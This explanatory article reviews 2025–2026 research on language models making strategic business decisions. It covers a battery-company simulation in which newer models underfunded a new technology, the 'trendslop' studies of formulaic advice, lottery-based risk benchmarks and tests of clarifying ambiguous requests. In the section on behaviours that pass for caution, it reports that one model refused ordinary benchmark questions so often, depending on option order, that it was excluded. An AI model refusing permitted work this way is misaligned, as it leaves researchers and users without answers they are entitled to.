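# Whether AI models can be trusted with strategic business decisions, and their tendency toward low-risk choices

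## What is a strategic decision, and what counts as a low-risk bias?

Managers and consultants now ask AI systems for advice on strategy, and researchers have begun to test whether these systems could set a company's strategy themselves. Some tests found that AI systems lean towards safe choices, such as spending on the existing business instead of a new one, while others found no such tendency. The results differ partly because "strategic" and "cautious" mean different things in different tests.

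A firm might have a profitable but ageing product that still brings in four fifths of its revenue, though cheaper competitors are arriving. Its engineers have a successor that might replace the product or might never find enough buyers. The firm has $20m to spend on research this year, and whatever it spends on the successor it can't spend on making the old product cheaper to produce. A manager gives an AI system the accounts, the customer surveys and the engineers' report, and asks how to divide the money.

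The AI system here is a language model ("model" for short), which learns from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply. Examples include OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A model that acts through software tools over many steps, instead of answering once, is called an agent. An agent could look up sales figures, commission a survey, move money between projects and check the results the next quarter.

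Older kinds of AI were little use for a question like the manager's. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, point out that those systems needed well-structured, repeatable data. Game-playing programs could practise on millions of games of chess or Go, but the firm has no record of a million other firms in its position. A language model can read the briefing in ordinary language and reply without such a record, though its reply may not be good.

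### What makes a decision strategic

A strategic decision is a commitment of resources that shapes a firm's long-term results, is hard to reverse, and is made under uncertainty. Allen and McDonald collect five features from earlier research, and the successor decision has all of them. Its parts depend on one another, since the price of the old product determines how much cash there is for the new one. The stakes are high. The commitment runs over several years and is only partly reversible, because the firm can cancel the project but cannot get back three years of research spending. Feedback is late and noisy, so a bad first year may mean a bad product or only a slow market. There is no clear precedent or rule to follow.

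*What Makes a Decision Strategic?* (Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger, 2018) argues that importance is a poor test of whether a decision is strategic and that interdependence is a better one. A strategic decision depends on other decisions the firm is making at the same time, on the decisions of other parties such as rivals, and on earlier or later decisions. Paying a large tax bill is important but may barely affect the firm's other choices. Hiring one engineer looks minor but can be strategic if rivals want the same person and the whole successor project depends on the hire. Van den Steen's *A Formal Theory of Strategy* (2017) similarly defines a strategy as the smallest set of choices that guides or forces the rest. For example, the firm's choice of successor guides which factory it builds and which customers it visits.

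Managers often misjudge which decisions are strategic. The *Special Issue Introduction* (2018) by Leiblein and colleagues describes a classification by Lovallo and Sibony that includes "hyped" decisions, which people call strategic although they are not, and "hidden" decisions, which are strategic although nobody calls them that.

Researchers can make the same mistake when they test models. Whether a firm should sell a distinctive product or a cheap one is a question about strategy, but it has little of the structure of a strategic decision if a model can answer it in one word and nothing later depends on the answer. Allen and McDonald criticize most earlier studies on these grounds, because they tested single, narrow tasks such as rating a business plan.

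The features that make a decision strategic also make it hard to judge afterwards whether it was a good one. If the firm spends $10m on the successor and the successor fails, the decision may still have been right, just as a bet at favourable odds is a good bet even when it loses. To find out, one would have to run the same years many times, which is possible only in a simulation. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares strategy with algorithmic trading, where firms handed decisions to machines fairly quickly once an agreed measure showed that they did better. In strategy, feedback is slower, it is harder to tell which action caused which result, and people do not fully agree on the objective.

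Allen and McDonald analysed the results of 249 MBA students who each managed a simulated battery company with an old technology and a new one. The correlation between a student's total profit and final revenue from the new technology was −0.07, so one result barely predicted the other. Anyone who wants a single score for strategic skill has to decide how much each result counts, which is a judgement about the company's purpose.

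The manager in the example made no such judgement. They asked for the money to be divided but didn't say whether the firm wants profit this year, revenue in ten years or simply to survive. A vague goal is an instruction like this one, which requests a decision without specifying what to maximise or how much risk to accept. Allen and McDonald deliberately used one in their main test, because the students who play the simulation get no target either, and neither do many real managers. But a vague goal makes the answer harder to interpret. A model that puts all $20m into the old product may be avoiding risk, or it may have assumed that the firm wants profit soon. In the second case, any fault lies in its guess about the goal.

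### Expected value, certainty equivalents and risk aversion

Risk aversion has an exact meaning, and it is easiest to see in a case where the odds are known. Suppose the firm owns a patent. It can sell the patent for a sure $9m, or keep it and face an even chance of earning $4m or $16m. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. For keeping the patent it is

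0.5 × $4m + 0.5 × $16m = $10m.

A risk-neutral person considers only expected value and keeps the patent. Selling it means giving up $1m on average in return for certainty, which shows risk aversion, a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with a higher expected value.

The sale does not show how strong the aversion is. Measuring that requires the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a decision-maker values exactly as much as the gamble. A risk-neutral owner's certainty equivalent is $10m. An owner who accepts $9m has a certainty equivalent of at most $9m, but it could be $8.9m or $5m. To find it, a researcher repeats the offer with different sure amounts and looks for the point where the answer switches. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) does this with language models, always using gambles with even odds. If a model switched at $8.5m in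 the patent case, it would be giving up $1.5m of expected value, or 15%, to avoid the gamble.

Mikaelson and colleagues note that people may turn down a gamble because they dislike uncertainty or because each extra dollar is worth less to them. Suppose an owner values money by its square root. In millions, the gamble is then worth (√4 + √16) / 2 = 3 to that owner, and the sure $9m is worth √9, also 3. The owner is indifferent between them without disliking uncertainty itself. Economic models often combine the two reasons into one number. Keeping them separate helps when advising a company, because a company can say something definite about what money is worth to it. To a company with billions in the bank, $16m is worth about four times as much as $4m. A small firm that owes its bank $6m next month may not survive the $4m outcome, so it has good reason to sell.

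So choosing the sure $9m is not in itself a bias. A low-risk bias is a tendency to choose the safer option more often than the firm's goals and the evidence warrant, and nobody can establish one without some account of those goals. (When caution really is a mistake for a firm is a question of its own.)

### Three behaviours that pass for caution

The odds were given for the patent but not for the successor product, where "caution" usually means protecting the existing business instead. The standard terms come from March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. Exploitation is improving what the firm already does, through refinement, efficiency and execution. Exploration is searching for something new, through experiment and risk-taking. A firm needs both, and they compete for the same scarce resources.

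A manager can prefer exploitation for reasons other than risk aversion. In March's account, returns from exploration are less certain, but they also arrive later, and the two activities can differ in expected value and in who benefits. A manager might favour the old product out of impatience, or because the successor looks like a bad bet. Suppose the successor costs $10m and brings in $30m if it works and nothing if it fails. A risk-neutral manager invests if the chance of success is above one in three, so one who puts the chance at 25% will refuse and another who puts it at 50% will invest. Since nobody knows the true chance, an observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether the manager is pessimistic about the product or averse to risk.

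Protecting the old product may not be the low-risk choice. It makes next year's results more predictable, but over ten years it leaves the firm dependent on a single product that competitors are undercutting.

Other answers avoid the choice. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) put pairs of opposed strategies to several models. When they let ChatGPT answer without picking a side, it frequently recommended doing both, for example being both the distinctive producer and the low-cost one. A hybrid answer like this recommends two options that compete for the same resources. A request for more data can also avoid the choice, if the data will not arrive before the decision is due. A half-funded successor can be the worst result available, even if the advice sounded prudent, because the firm pays for the research and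 never gets a product it can sell.

Romasanta and colleagues advise managers to treat any hybrid strategy from a model as a red flag, which seems too strong as a general rule. Allen and McDonald report that the best results in the battery simulation usually come from keeping the old business healthy while making early, modest investments in the new one, although spreading the budget over too many projects is also a common way to fail. The important test is whether the answer commits the firm to anything. "Give the successor $6m a year for three years, and cancel these two projects to pay for it" is a commitment, even though both products get money. "Invest in both" is not, because the manager still has to decide how much to spend on each product and what to cut.

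Refusing to answer is also different from making a low-risk choice. Mikaelson and colleagues excluded Claude Opus 5.5 from their main analysis because it refused so often. On one question, about how much independence an AI system should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did. A considered view about risk would be unlikely to depend on the order of the options. Counting those refusals as cautious choices would make the model look risk-averse, though they probably have more to do with its safety filter.

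A model can show one of these behaviours without the others, so evidence for one is not evidence for another. It might calculate expected values correctly in the patent case and still underfund the successor, because it expects the successor to fail or takes profit to be the goal. Different tests of the same preference can also give different results. GPT-5 favoured the old technology in the battery simulation, whereas ChatGPT leaned towards exploration when Romasanta and colleagues asked it to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues say there is no guarantee that a model's answers about lotteries predict what it does as an agent. Several models also became more cautious as the lottery sums grew, so a test with small stakes would have understated their caution.

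Research on people gives a more basic reason to doubt that gambles can stand in for strategy. A classification of decisions in *Harvard Business Review* (2013) puts personal investments among the choices where the decision-maker cannot control the outcome and is not competing with anyone. It puts strategic decisions in the opposite category, where managers can influence the outcome and have to beat rivals. Rosenzweig, in *The four categories of decision making*, adds that such decisions are hard to study in controlled laboratory experiments, so researchers know less about how to make them well. The owner of the patent can only wait for the coin to land, while the firm with the successor can improve its odds by hiring better engineers, cutting the price or finding a first large customer. A test with fixed probabilities leaves out this ability to influence the outcome.

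### Analysing, recommending, deciding

What it means to trust the model also depends on the job. If the manager asks it only for analysis, such as summarising the surveys or estimating how fast competitors' prices are falling, trust means confidence that the facts and arithmetic are right, and a colleague can check both. If the manager asks it to recommend how to divide the $20m, the firm is also relying on how the model weighs one aim against another, though people still make the decision and answer for it. If the firm lets an agent decide and act, the agent commits the money before anyone has reviewed its reasoning, and only the limits the firm set beforehand protect it.

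Csaszar and colleagues describe a similar ladder as a career, in which the model starts as an analyst and then becomes an associate who proposes options. Above the associate, a "bounded operator" makes recurring decisions within explicit limits, such as adjusting prices when a competitor moves. At the top, a "strategic executive" proposes or carries out mergers and entries into new markets. The levels reflect how much discretion the firm grants, which is separate from how hard the thinking is. A firm could reasonably let a simple program set thousands of prices a day while limiting a far more capable model to writing summaries.

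A low-risk bias would do different harm depending on the AI's role. In an analysis, it might appear as a slightly low sales forecast for the successor, and a manager who then turned the project down would believe the decision was entirely their own. A hybrid recommendation mostly wastes the manager's time. An agent that keeps asking for more data is a more serious problem, because the old product meanwhile keeps the budget it had last year.

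## What do models do when they manage a firm without a stated goal?

Allen and McDonald had models run a simulated company for up to eight simulated years without telling them what to aim for. Like the firm with the ageing product, the company had too little research money for both its old technology and its new one. Results generally improved with each generation of models released until early 2025. Several of the most capable models released after that scored below the average business student, partly because they kept the research money in the old technology. *Strategy Science* published the study in March 2026, but the runs date from August and December 2025, so they cover no models released after December 2025.

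### Eight years at a battery company

The simulation is a teaching exercise called Back Bay Battery, which Clayton Christensen and Willy Shih wrote for business schools. Christensen is best known for the theory of disruptive innovation, which explains how successful companies lose their markets to new technologies that looked unpromising at first. The player is the general manager of a fictional battery manufacturer. At the start, the company gets about 80% of its revenue from its core product, the absorbed glass mat battery, and the other 20% from its emerging product, the supercapacitor. It sells to three markets (cars, warehouse equipment and backup power supplies), and customers in each want something different from a battery.

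Every year the player looks through sales figures, customer preferences and market news, then enters 14 numbers. These are a sales forecast, a price and five research budgets for each technology. Each budget funds one feature, such as how much energy the technology stores or how fast it recharges.

The forecasts matter more than they seem to, because research spending cannot exceed 3% of the revenue they imply. A forecast worth $170m allows about $5m for research, to divide among ten possible projects. A manager could forecast higher sales to get more research money, but the manager loses the job, and the run ends, in any of these cases:

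- unit sales fall 50% short of the forecast in a single year;
- they stay more than 20% short for more than three years;
- the company makes a loss three years in a row.

A forecast 30% above actual sales produces a 23% shortfall, so a manager who inflated forecasts by that much every year would eventually lose the job. Forecasting double the actual sales ends the run at once.

Around year 4, foreign competitors push down the price of the old battery and its sales drop. Good management can't prevent this, but it can reduce the effect if the company has already paid for research into making the battery more cheaply, which leaves room to cut the price.

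Progress in supercapacitor research, by contrast, accumulates, and a single year of exploratory spending almost never pays off. The company has to fund the same few features for several years, choosing those where the product falls short of what customers want. Once the technology crosses a threshold, sales can grow exponentially. Suppose this takes four years of funding. A manager who starts in year 1 with modest sums has a supercapacitor to sell just as sales of the old battery weaken. A manager who waits until the decline shows up in the accounts starts in year 5, with a research budget that has shrunk along with revenue, and has no supercapacitor to sell until the run is nearly over.

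A manager can also move too early. Spending heavily on the supercapacitor from the start can cut deeply into the old business's profits, which pay for the research, and the manager can then lose the job. Ignoring the supercapacitor is safer and can produce a high total profit over the eight years, but it typically leaves the company weaker than it started.

In the simulation, the same decisions always lead to the same results, so all the uncertainty comes from the player not knowing the rules. Unlike in the patent example, a researcher therefore can't calculate the expected value a model gave up by refusing to invest. The simulation can show that a model favours exploitation over exploration, but not how much of that preference is risk aversion.

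### How the models played

Allen and McDonald wrote a program that sent each year's information to the model as text and entered the model's decisions into the simulation. The model had to return the 14 numbers with an explanation of its strategy. If the numbers were in the wrong format or exceeded the budget, it got up to three chances to correct them. The study covered 21 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and 13 open models that anyone can download, such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

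The standard instruction began "Please make the requested strategic decisions for the upcoming year" and told the model to use the information provided. It named no objective. A model that took "the upcoming year" literally might favour that year's profit, though every model received the same wording.

Business schools have used the exercise for years, so a model might remember how to win. To disguise it, Allen and McDonald renamed the company "EnergyCo", the old battery "AeroBond Matrix" and the supercapacitor "Quantum Storage Cell", and wrote a completely new opening briefing. They then tested the disguise on six models. When asked about Back Bay Battery by name, four of the six gave detailed descriptions that matched the public teaching materials. When asked about the EnergyCo simulation, four made up a description, two said they didn't know it, and none gave useful advice.

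That check covers only the name, and a model could still recognise the case from its structure, since each run presents a battery company with an old technology, a new one and three familiar kinds of customer. But recall is unlikely to explain the main finding, because several of the newest models did worse than the older ones, even though they can presumably recall the teaching materials at least as well.

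The comparison group was 249 second-year MBA students at a leading American business school, in five classes between 2018 and 2025. Allen and McDonald counted only each student's first full attempt, at the same difficulty setting. The students earned an average total profit of $62.1m, with a standard error of $5.1m. This implies a standard deviation of about $80m, which is larger than the average. Some students must have done very well and others very badly, so "better than the average student" is a fairly loose standard.

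### Better until early 2025, then worse

The study ranked the models by a composite score, from 0 to 1, that combined total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology.

In the August 2025 runs, the models from 2022 and 2023 scored well below the students, and GPT-3.5 did worst. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and two small OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, scored above the student average, with o3-mini highest. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the strongest models available that summer, but they scored below the students and only slightly above the much older GPT-4 Turbo. Allen and McDonald added four newer models in December 2025, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, also scored below the student average. The open models generally scored well below the proprietary ones, and their scores had stopped improving but showed no clear decline.

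GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored low because they earned very little total revenue and very little from the new technology, although their profits were relatively high. In one explanation, GPT-5 wrote "Pause all QSC R&D", because the research would take a long time to pay off and the product did not match what customers wanted at that point. ("QSC" is the disguised supercapacitor.) Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did better, wrote of defending the core business while making "measured progress" with the new one.

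GPT-5 gives two reasons in its explanation, the long lead time and the poor fit with current demand, and neither is about uncertainty. A long lead time is a good reason to stop the research if the owner wants profit next year, but a reason to start at once if the owner cares about year 8. The supercapacitor does fit current demand poorly, since it starts as a niche product, but the research is meant to improve that fit. A manager with a short horizon could have given the same explanation, and so could one who misjudged how the technology would develop. Allen and McDonald call the newest models "risk averse", but nothing in this explanation supports risk aversion over a short horizon or a misjudgment.

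Newer models also did not always do worse. The versions of o3 and o4-mini in the study are both dated 16 April 2025, but the smaller o4-mini came second overall, while o3 finished below the students. The version of Claude Sonnet 4, another high scorer, dates from a month later. Among the models from that spring, results differed between lighter and heavier models as much as between older and newer ones.

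Allen and McDonald also plotted the composite score against two general measures of ability: GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and LM Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Up to o4-mini, models that did better on the science questions also ran the battery company better. Among the latest models, that relationship turned negative. The relationship with LM Arena scores flattened or reversed. Allen and McDonald suggest that training for chat, coding and science may have weakened the models' ability to handle uncertainty, but the simulation did not test this. The downturn also rests on a handful of models, so it is weak evidence of a general rule. Still, in August 2025, a model's science score would have been a poor basis for choosing it for this job.

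### Removing the threat of dismissal

The newest models tended to be dismissed earlier than the others, which left their companies fewer years to collect revenue. This explains part of their low score, but their revenue was also low in the years they kept the job. To see how much the dismissal rules mattered, Allen and McDonald ran an easier version of the simulation without them, testing the earlier models in August 2025 and the later ones at the end of December.

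The broad pattern held. GPT-5 and o3 again made high profits but earned little from the new technology, so early dismissal cannot be the whole explanation. Allen and McDonald describe two large exceptions in an endnote. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest model in the study, ranked first overall, and o3-mini, which had won the main test, did noticeably worse.

o3-mini fell because its lead had often come more from conservative pricing, which lowered its chance of dismissal, than from bold investment. In many runs it spent very little on the supercapacitor and still finished with about $50m of revenue from it. Once dismissal was impossible, careful pricing lost much of its value, and models of similar age that had invested more in the new technology tended to overtake o3-mini.

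This changes what the main ranking means. The model with the best score was in one respect the most careful manager. Several of the models that protected the old business lost the job early, which an owner would not want from a cautious manager. Caution about prices and caution about research are separate tendencies, but the composite score under the standard rules combines them with competence at forecasting sales.

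GPT-5.2, one of the newest models, managed this company better than all the others once a bad forecast no longer ended the run. This also weakens the claim that the most advanced models were in decline.

### Naming a goal

GPT-5 may have protected the old battery only because it assumed the goal was profit. Allen and McDonald tested this by adding a sentence to the instruction. The sentence included the words "your goal is to make investments to maximize revenue from the emerging technology" and a request to keep the existing markets profitable.

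Adding this sentence barely helped, which suggests that a wrong guess about the goal was not the whole problem. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did marginally better than before but still trailed the lighter models that had received no goal. The lighter models reacted much more strongly to the sentence. Those like o3-mini, which had done well with the open-ended instruction, moved too much money into the new technology, lost the profits of the core business and were out of the job much sooner. With the new instruction, performance improved roughly linearly from earlier to later models, but the average score was significantly lower than before.

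This is the study's best evidence that the newest models had some difficulty beyond misreading the goal, because they could shift their attention when told to but couldn't turn that into a good result. However, a model could have followed the new instruction well and still scored poorly, for two reasons. The added sentence set its deadline at "the end of year 10", but the simulation lasts eight years, so a model that planned for year 10 could have been building up sales that the final score missed. The composite score also gave final-year revenue from the new technology only a third of the weight.

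A fairer test would tell the models that profit, revenue and the new technology count equally toward the score, and then check whether the newest models still underfund the supercapacitor. The study did not include this test. It compared giving no goal with giving a lopsided goal, to grow the new business, and a real board would usually want something between the two. The lopsided goal may be the more worrying case for a manager who uses these models. With several models, it led to a worse outcome than leaving the goal open, even though it seems an obvious remedy for too much caution.

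### What the composite score counts

The ranking depends on how the study turns three results into one number. For each result, the worst run in the data gets 0, the best gets 1, and every other run gets a value according to where it falls between them. The composite score is the unweighted average of the three values.

Companies A and B are invented. Company A does what GPT-5 tended to do and earns a lot of profit with little growth. Company B does moderately well at everything.

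| | Profit | Total revenue | New-technology revenue | Composite, equal weights | Composite, profit 70%, others 15% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Company B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With equal weights, A scores (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.43 and B wins easily. If profit counts for 70%, A scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.69 and wins. The order flips when the weight on profit passes four sevenths, or about 57%, even though neither company has changed what it did.

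Equal weights favour growth here because two thirds of the score comes from closely related revenue measures and one third from profit. Among the models, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology had a correlation of 0.76, even though Allen and McDonald had subtracted the second from the first to reduce the overlap. The correlation was lower among the students, at 0.56.

The composite also depends on how results are scaled. Sales of the new technology can grow exponentially, so one very successful run can lower the scaled scores of all the others. If another run earned five times as much from the new technology as the previous best, A's 0.1 would become 0.02 and B's 0.6 would become 0.12. At equal weights, their composites would then be 0.41 and 0.44, and B's large lead would nearly disappear even though neither had performed any differently. Allen and McDonald acknowledge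 that the score is sensitive to the weights and has no meaning outside its own data set, and they ask readers to look at the underlying results too.

The claim that the newest models are biased assumes that their choices were too safe, but that depends on the firm's goals, and this firm had no stated goals. An owner who wanted to take as much cash as possible out of the company over eight years might have been pleased with GPT-5, while one who wanted a company worth having in year 9 would have been alarmed. The composite score reflects something closer to the second owner's view. That view is reasonable, and most business professors would probably share it, but the models had no information indicating that the researchers held it.

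GPT-5 would still have played badly, whatever the owner wanted, if a better manager could have made the same profit and also built up the new business. There is some support for this in the data. Across the models, profit had a weak positive correlation (0.20) with final-year revenue from the new technology, so growth did not generally come at the expense of profit. But runs that did badly on both could produce that correlation even if the strongest runs had to choose between profit and growth.

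The solid finding is therefore that several of the most capable models of 2025, when given no goal, behaved as if the goal were profit from the existing business. This is a narrower finding than the word "bias" suggests. A manager who gave one of these models a vague instruction would have got that goal by default, perhaps without noticing.

### One simulation and one group of students

Back Bay Battery is a teaching simulation, and its designers made the new technology reward patient investment. Outside the classroom, many promising new technologies fail however patiently a company funds them. A manager who always refused to invest in new technology would do badly in this simulation but might do well in an industry where most new technologies fail. To distinguish a bias from a pessimistic but defensible forecast, a researcher would need to run several simulations, including some in which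 the new technology fails, and check whether the model invests in the right ones. Allen and McDonald themselves call for families of scenarios that vary in similar ways.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) raises a related objection, that simulations test performance against known payoffs and so cannot test foresight about truly uncertain events. The objection is fair about foresight, but it applies less to the narrower question of how a model divides money when it does not know the payoffs, as is true of every first-time player.

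Csaszar and colleagues, who edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, point out that the simulation leaves out office politics, outside stakeholders, and real rivals who respond to what the company does. The models also didn't act as agents, since the program gave them the information each year and they never had to decide what to find out.

The students are a poor baseline for reasons besides their uneven results. They were taking a course on exploration, exploitation and disruption, which probably led them to expect that the new technology would matter and so gave them a hint about the goal that the models lacked. But they played in their own time with no grade at stake, so some may not have tried hard. The later classes were told not to use ChatGPT, but nobody could check whether they did. Allen and McDonald found that the comparison with the models was nearly the same whichever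 classes they used, and they treat the students only as context. The comparison between models is sounder because all of them saw the same disguised text and followed the same rules.

A more practical problem is the age of the results, since the newest models in the study date from late 2025. Allen and McDonald refer readers to a web page, *BBB Benchmark*, for the latest results, but its text describes a "recent regression" and names no model from 2026. The nearest evidence from later models comes from other tests. In *Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026), simulated firms run by Claude Opus 5.5 and a model called Luna 6 tended to recognise a coming change in technology and then build close to what they already owned. However, there were only four runs, and the same model that ran each firm also judged it. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists a "conservative default under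 ambiguity" among the failures of five models that had to move capital between business units, but these were small or older models, with one run per scenario. Both results are consistent with the battery simulation, but neither shows whether today's strongest models would still underfund the supercapacitor. The code for the battery test is public, so anyone with access to the simulation could test them.

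## What do models advise when asked to choose a strategy?

Far more managers will ask a model a strategic question, such as whether to compete on price or on quality, than will give it a whole company to run. When Romasanta and colleagues put such questions to seven models, the models mostly picked the same side whatever the firm, usually the fashionable one. The researchers named this pattern "trendslop". It only partly resembles the caution GPT-5 showed in the battery simulation, because the models preferred small improvements to radical innovation but also preferred the long term to the short term.

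### Seven either-or choices

Each question set out two opposed strategies and asked the model to pick one. The seven models included GPT-5, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek.

The table below shows which side the models usually chose. It draws on two summaries of the study, *AI Strategy Consulting* from the University of Duisburg-Essen and *The Wrong Question* from The Profit Elevator, a business newsletter. The answers on collaboration, decentralisation and innovation come from the newsletter, which is the weaker source. The last column is a judgement about a typical firm and does not come from the study.

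| Choice | Usual answer | Is it the lower-risk side? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive product or low-cost product | Distinctive | Depends on the firm |
| Use AI to assist workers or to replace them | Assist | Usually |
| Long term or short term | Long term | Usually not |
| Collaborate with rivals or compete | Collaborate (DeepSeek chose to compete) | Often |
| Decentralise or centralise decisions | Decentralise | Depends on the firm |
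| Incremental or radical innovation | Incremental | Yes |
| Exploration or exploitation | Split: ChatGPT leaned to exploration, others to exploitation | Only exploitation |

The researchers also checked whether better prompts would change the advice. In about 15,000 trials, they reworded the prompts, for example to ask for the pros and cons of each option, and varied the type of company, from start-ups to conglomerates. Neither made much difference. Detailed information about the company shifted the advice by about 11%, according to the marketing newsletter Weekly AI Marketing Brief. Reversing the order of the two options also changed some of the advice.

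The order of the options holds no information about the firm, so it should not affect the advice, but it did. This is a stronger reason to distrust the models than their preference for fashionable strategies, which might at least be good strategies. According to The Profit Elevator, the order effect was too small to overturn the general pattern but made the results less clear on some questions. Suppose a model recommends incremental innovation 70% of the time when that option comes first and 55% of the time when it comes second. It favors incremental innovation in both cases, but a manager who asks once can't tell whether the answer reflects the question or the order. Asking again with the options swapped takes almost no effort, and if the answer flips, the manager should give it little weight.

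### Does caution explain the answers?

A model with a general low-risk bias should consistently pick the safer option in each pair. The preference for incremental innovation fits this pattern, since small improvements to a known product have fairly predictable returns. So does using AI to assist workers rather than replace them, because a firm can drop an AI assistant more easily than it can rehire a department. Collaboration spreads the losses from a failure across several firms, although a rival may also learn something valuable.

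The preference for long-term investments does not fit a tendency toward low-risk choices, because these investments pay later and less predictably. ChatGPT's lean towards exploration doesn't fit that tendency either.

These answers are also hard to reconcile with what GPT-5 did in the battery simulation, where it stopped research on the new technology partly because of the long lead time. The difference may arise because choosing "long term" in an either-or question doesn't require giving anything up, whereas in the simulation every dollar for the new battery had to come out of a limited research budget. Asking a model to divide a fixed budget is therefore a better way for a manager to learn how it would allocate money than asking an either-or question.

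A preference for fashionable terms explains more of the table than caution does. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen summary, words like "differentiation" and "collaboration" have pleasant associations in business writing, while "commodification" and "hierarchy" have unpleasant ones. Few firms would describe their plan as commodification, even if they intended to sell the cheapest product. A model that rejects the word might accept "the lowest costs in the industry", so the wording of the options could account for part of the result.

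This explanation fits the models' preference for incremental innovation less well, because business writers praise disruption at least as much as steady improvement. That preference is the study's best evidence of caution, but it is one choice out of seven.

### Is the same answer every time a mistake?

*Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the researchers expected advice to vary if it was based on the details of each situation. That expectation is fair when the model has relevant details, but without them, giving everyone the same answer can be the best policy.

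Suppose 80% of firms do better with a distinctive product and 20% with a cheap one. An adviser who knows nothing else about a firm will be right 80% of the time by always recommending the distinctive product. An adviser who varied the advice, recommending it to a random 80% of firms and low cost to the rest, would be right only

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

The second adviser would look more thoughtful in a test that rewards variety, and would give worse advice.

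Advising firms to be distinctive may be a sound default, because only one or a few firms in an industry can have the lowest costs, while many can be distinctive in different ways. But it is bad advice for the few firms that could succeed through low costs. The Profit Elevator observes that advisers with this preference would produce no new Walmart. Advice that suits most firms may also lose its value when all their competitors receive it.

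A model may also give the same answer in trial after trial without strongly preferring it. A person who thought one option had a 60% chance of being better, and had to pick one, would pick it every time. Consistency makes a model's answer predictable, but it doesn't show how confident the model is or whether that confidence is justified.

The study didn't define a correct answer for each company, so it can't show how often the models were wrong. The small effect of context is suspicious, but knowing that a firm is a start-up doesn't settle whether it should compete on price. A stronger test would use pairs of similar cases that ought to get opposite advice. For example, one supermarket chain might have the lowest costs in its region and lose customers whenever it raises prices, while another has high costs but loyal customers. A model that recommended the same strategy to both would clearly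 be failing to use the evidence.

The models' preference for the long term comes closest to a demonstrable error. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen summary, models kept this preference even when short-term measures might be critical for survival. A firm that can't pay next month's wages needs cash first, almost regardless of its owners' goals.

### Why "do both" is a warning

When ChatGPT was free to recommend a hybrid of both options, it frequently did, but the either-or format can't show this. Romasanta and colleagues treat such answers as a warning because a strategy is supposed to specify what the firm will give up.

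*Strategy Trendslop*, a page by the strategy software maker StratNavApp, traces the worry to Michael Porter, the scholar best known for arguing that firms must choose between low cost and distinctiveness. Porter argued that a firm pursuing both can end up "stuck in the middle", with a product too ordinary to sell at a high price and too expensive to sell at a low one.

In an invented example, three firms make chairs. The first makes plain chairs for $60 and sells them for $75. The second spends $110 on each chair and sells it for $150, because customers want that design. The third tries to be both cheap and distinctive. Its chairs cost $90 to make, but buyers see little special about them and won't pay more than $95. The third firm earns $5 a chair, while the others earn $15 and $40, and it would lose money on every sale if it matched the first firm's price.

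How risky it is to advise "do both" depends on the options. Low cost and distinctiveness often conflict within the same factory, so the advice may be useless to a chair maker. Automation and assistance can apply to different jobs, so it may be correct for a bank, which could automate payments while giving its loan officers an AI assistant. The University of Duisburg-Essen summary recommends asking for a separate analysis of the risks and benefits of each option, which at least shows how they conflict.

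### Clarifying the question first

If a vague question produces a stock answer, a manager might get better advice by making the question clearer. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested this with 30 invented business cases. Ten were strategic, ten were medium-term decisions about resources and policy, and ten were day-to-day decisions. They sorted the ways in which a manager's request can be unclear into four types:

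- *Contextual uncertainty* means that relevant facts are missing or nobody can know them yet, such as how a rival will respond.
- *Definition imprecision* means that an important term is vague, such as a "highly effective" plan.
- *Knowledge inconsistency* means that goals, rules or facts contradict each other. For example, a firm's policy may require immediate payment of suppliers while its accounts show that it pays them after 90 days.
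- *Linguistic imprecision* means that a sentence has two readings. "All new and underperforming channels" could mean channels that are both new and underperforming, or all the channels in either group.

Each case contained three of the four types, and the models had to name exactly three. The reported precision was 0.956 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.922 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.878 for GPT-5.1 and 0.833 for DeepSeek 3.2. These scores are less impressive than they look, because choosing three types at random would give 0.75 on average. They correspond to Gemini identifying all three types in 26 of the 30 cases, Claude in 23, GPT-5.1 in 19 and DeepSeek in 15, compared with seven or eight expected from random guessing. The models had the most difficulty with sentences that could be read in two ways.

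The instructions also helped the models by defining the four types, giving examples and specifying that each request contained three of them. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a model would notice an unclear goal unprompted and ask about it before giving advice, which is what a manager with a vague question needs.

Three management academics then answered clarifying questions that Gemini had written. The researchers used the answers to produce two clearer versions of each case, one with a single ambiguity left and one with none. Gemini then recommended a decision for each of the 90 versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the recommendations from 1 to 5.

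Fully clarifying the cases raised the average grade for respecting the constraints in the request from 3.15 to 4.53. Grades for the quality of the reasoning, and for how far an experienced executive would agree with the advice, also rose. Some of the gain on constraints is nearly automatic, since a model can hardly respect a vague constraint.

The grade for how easily a manager could act on the advice barely changed. Advice based on guesses looked as ready to use as advice based on answers, so a specific, confident plan is not a reliable sign that the model understood the question.

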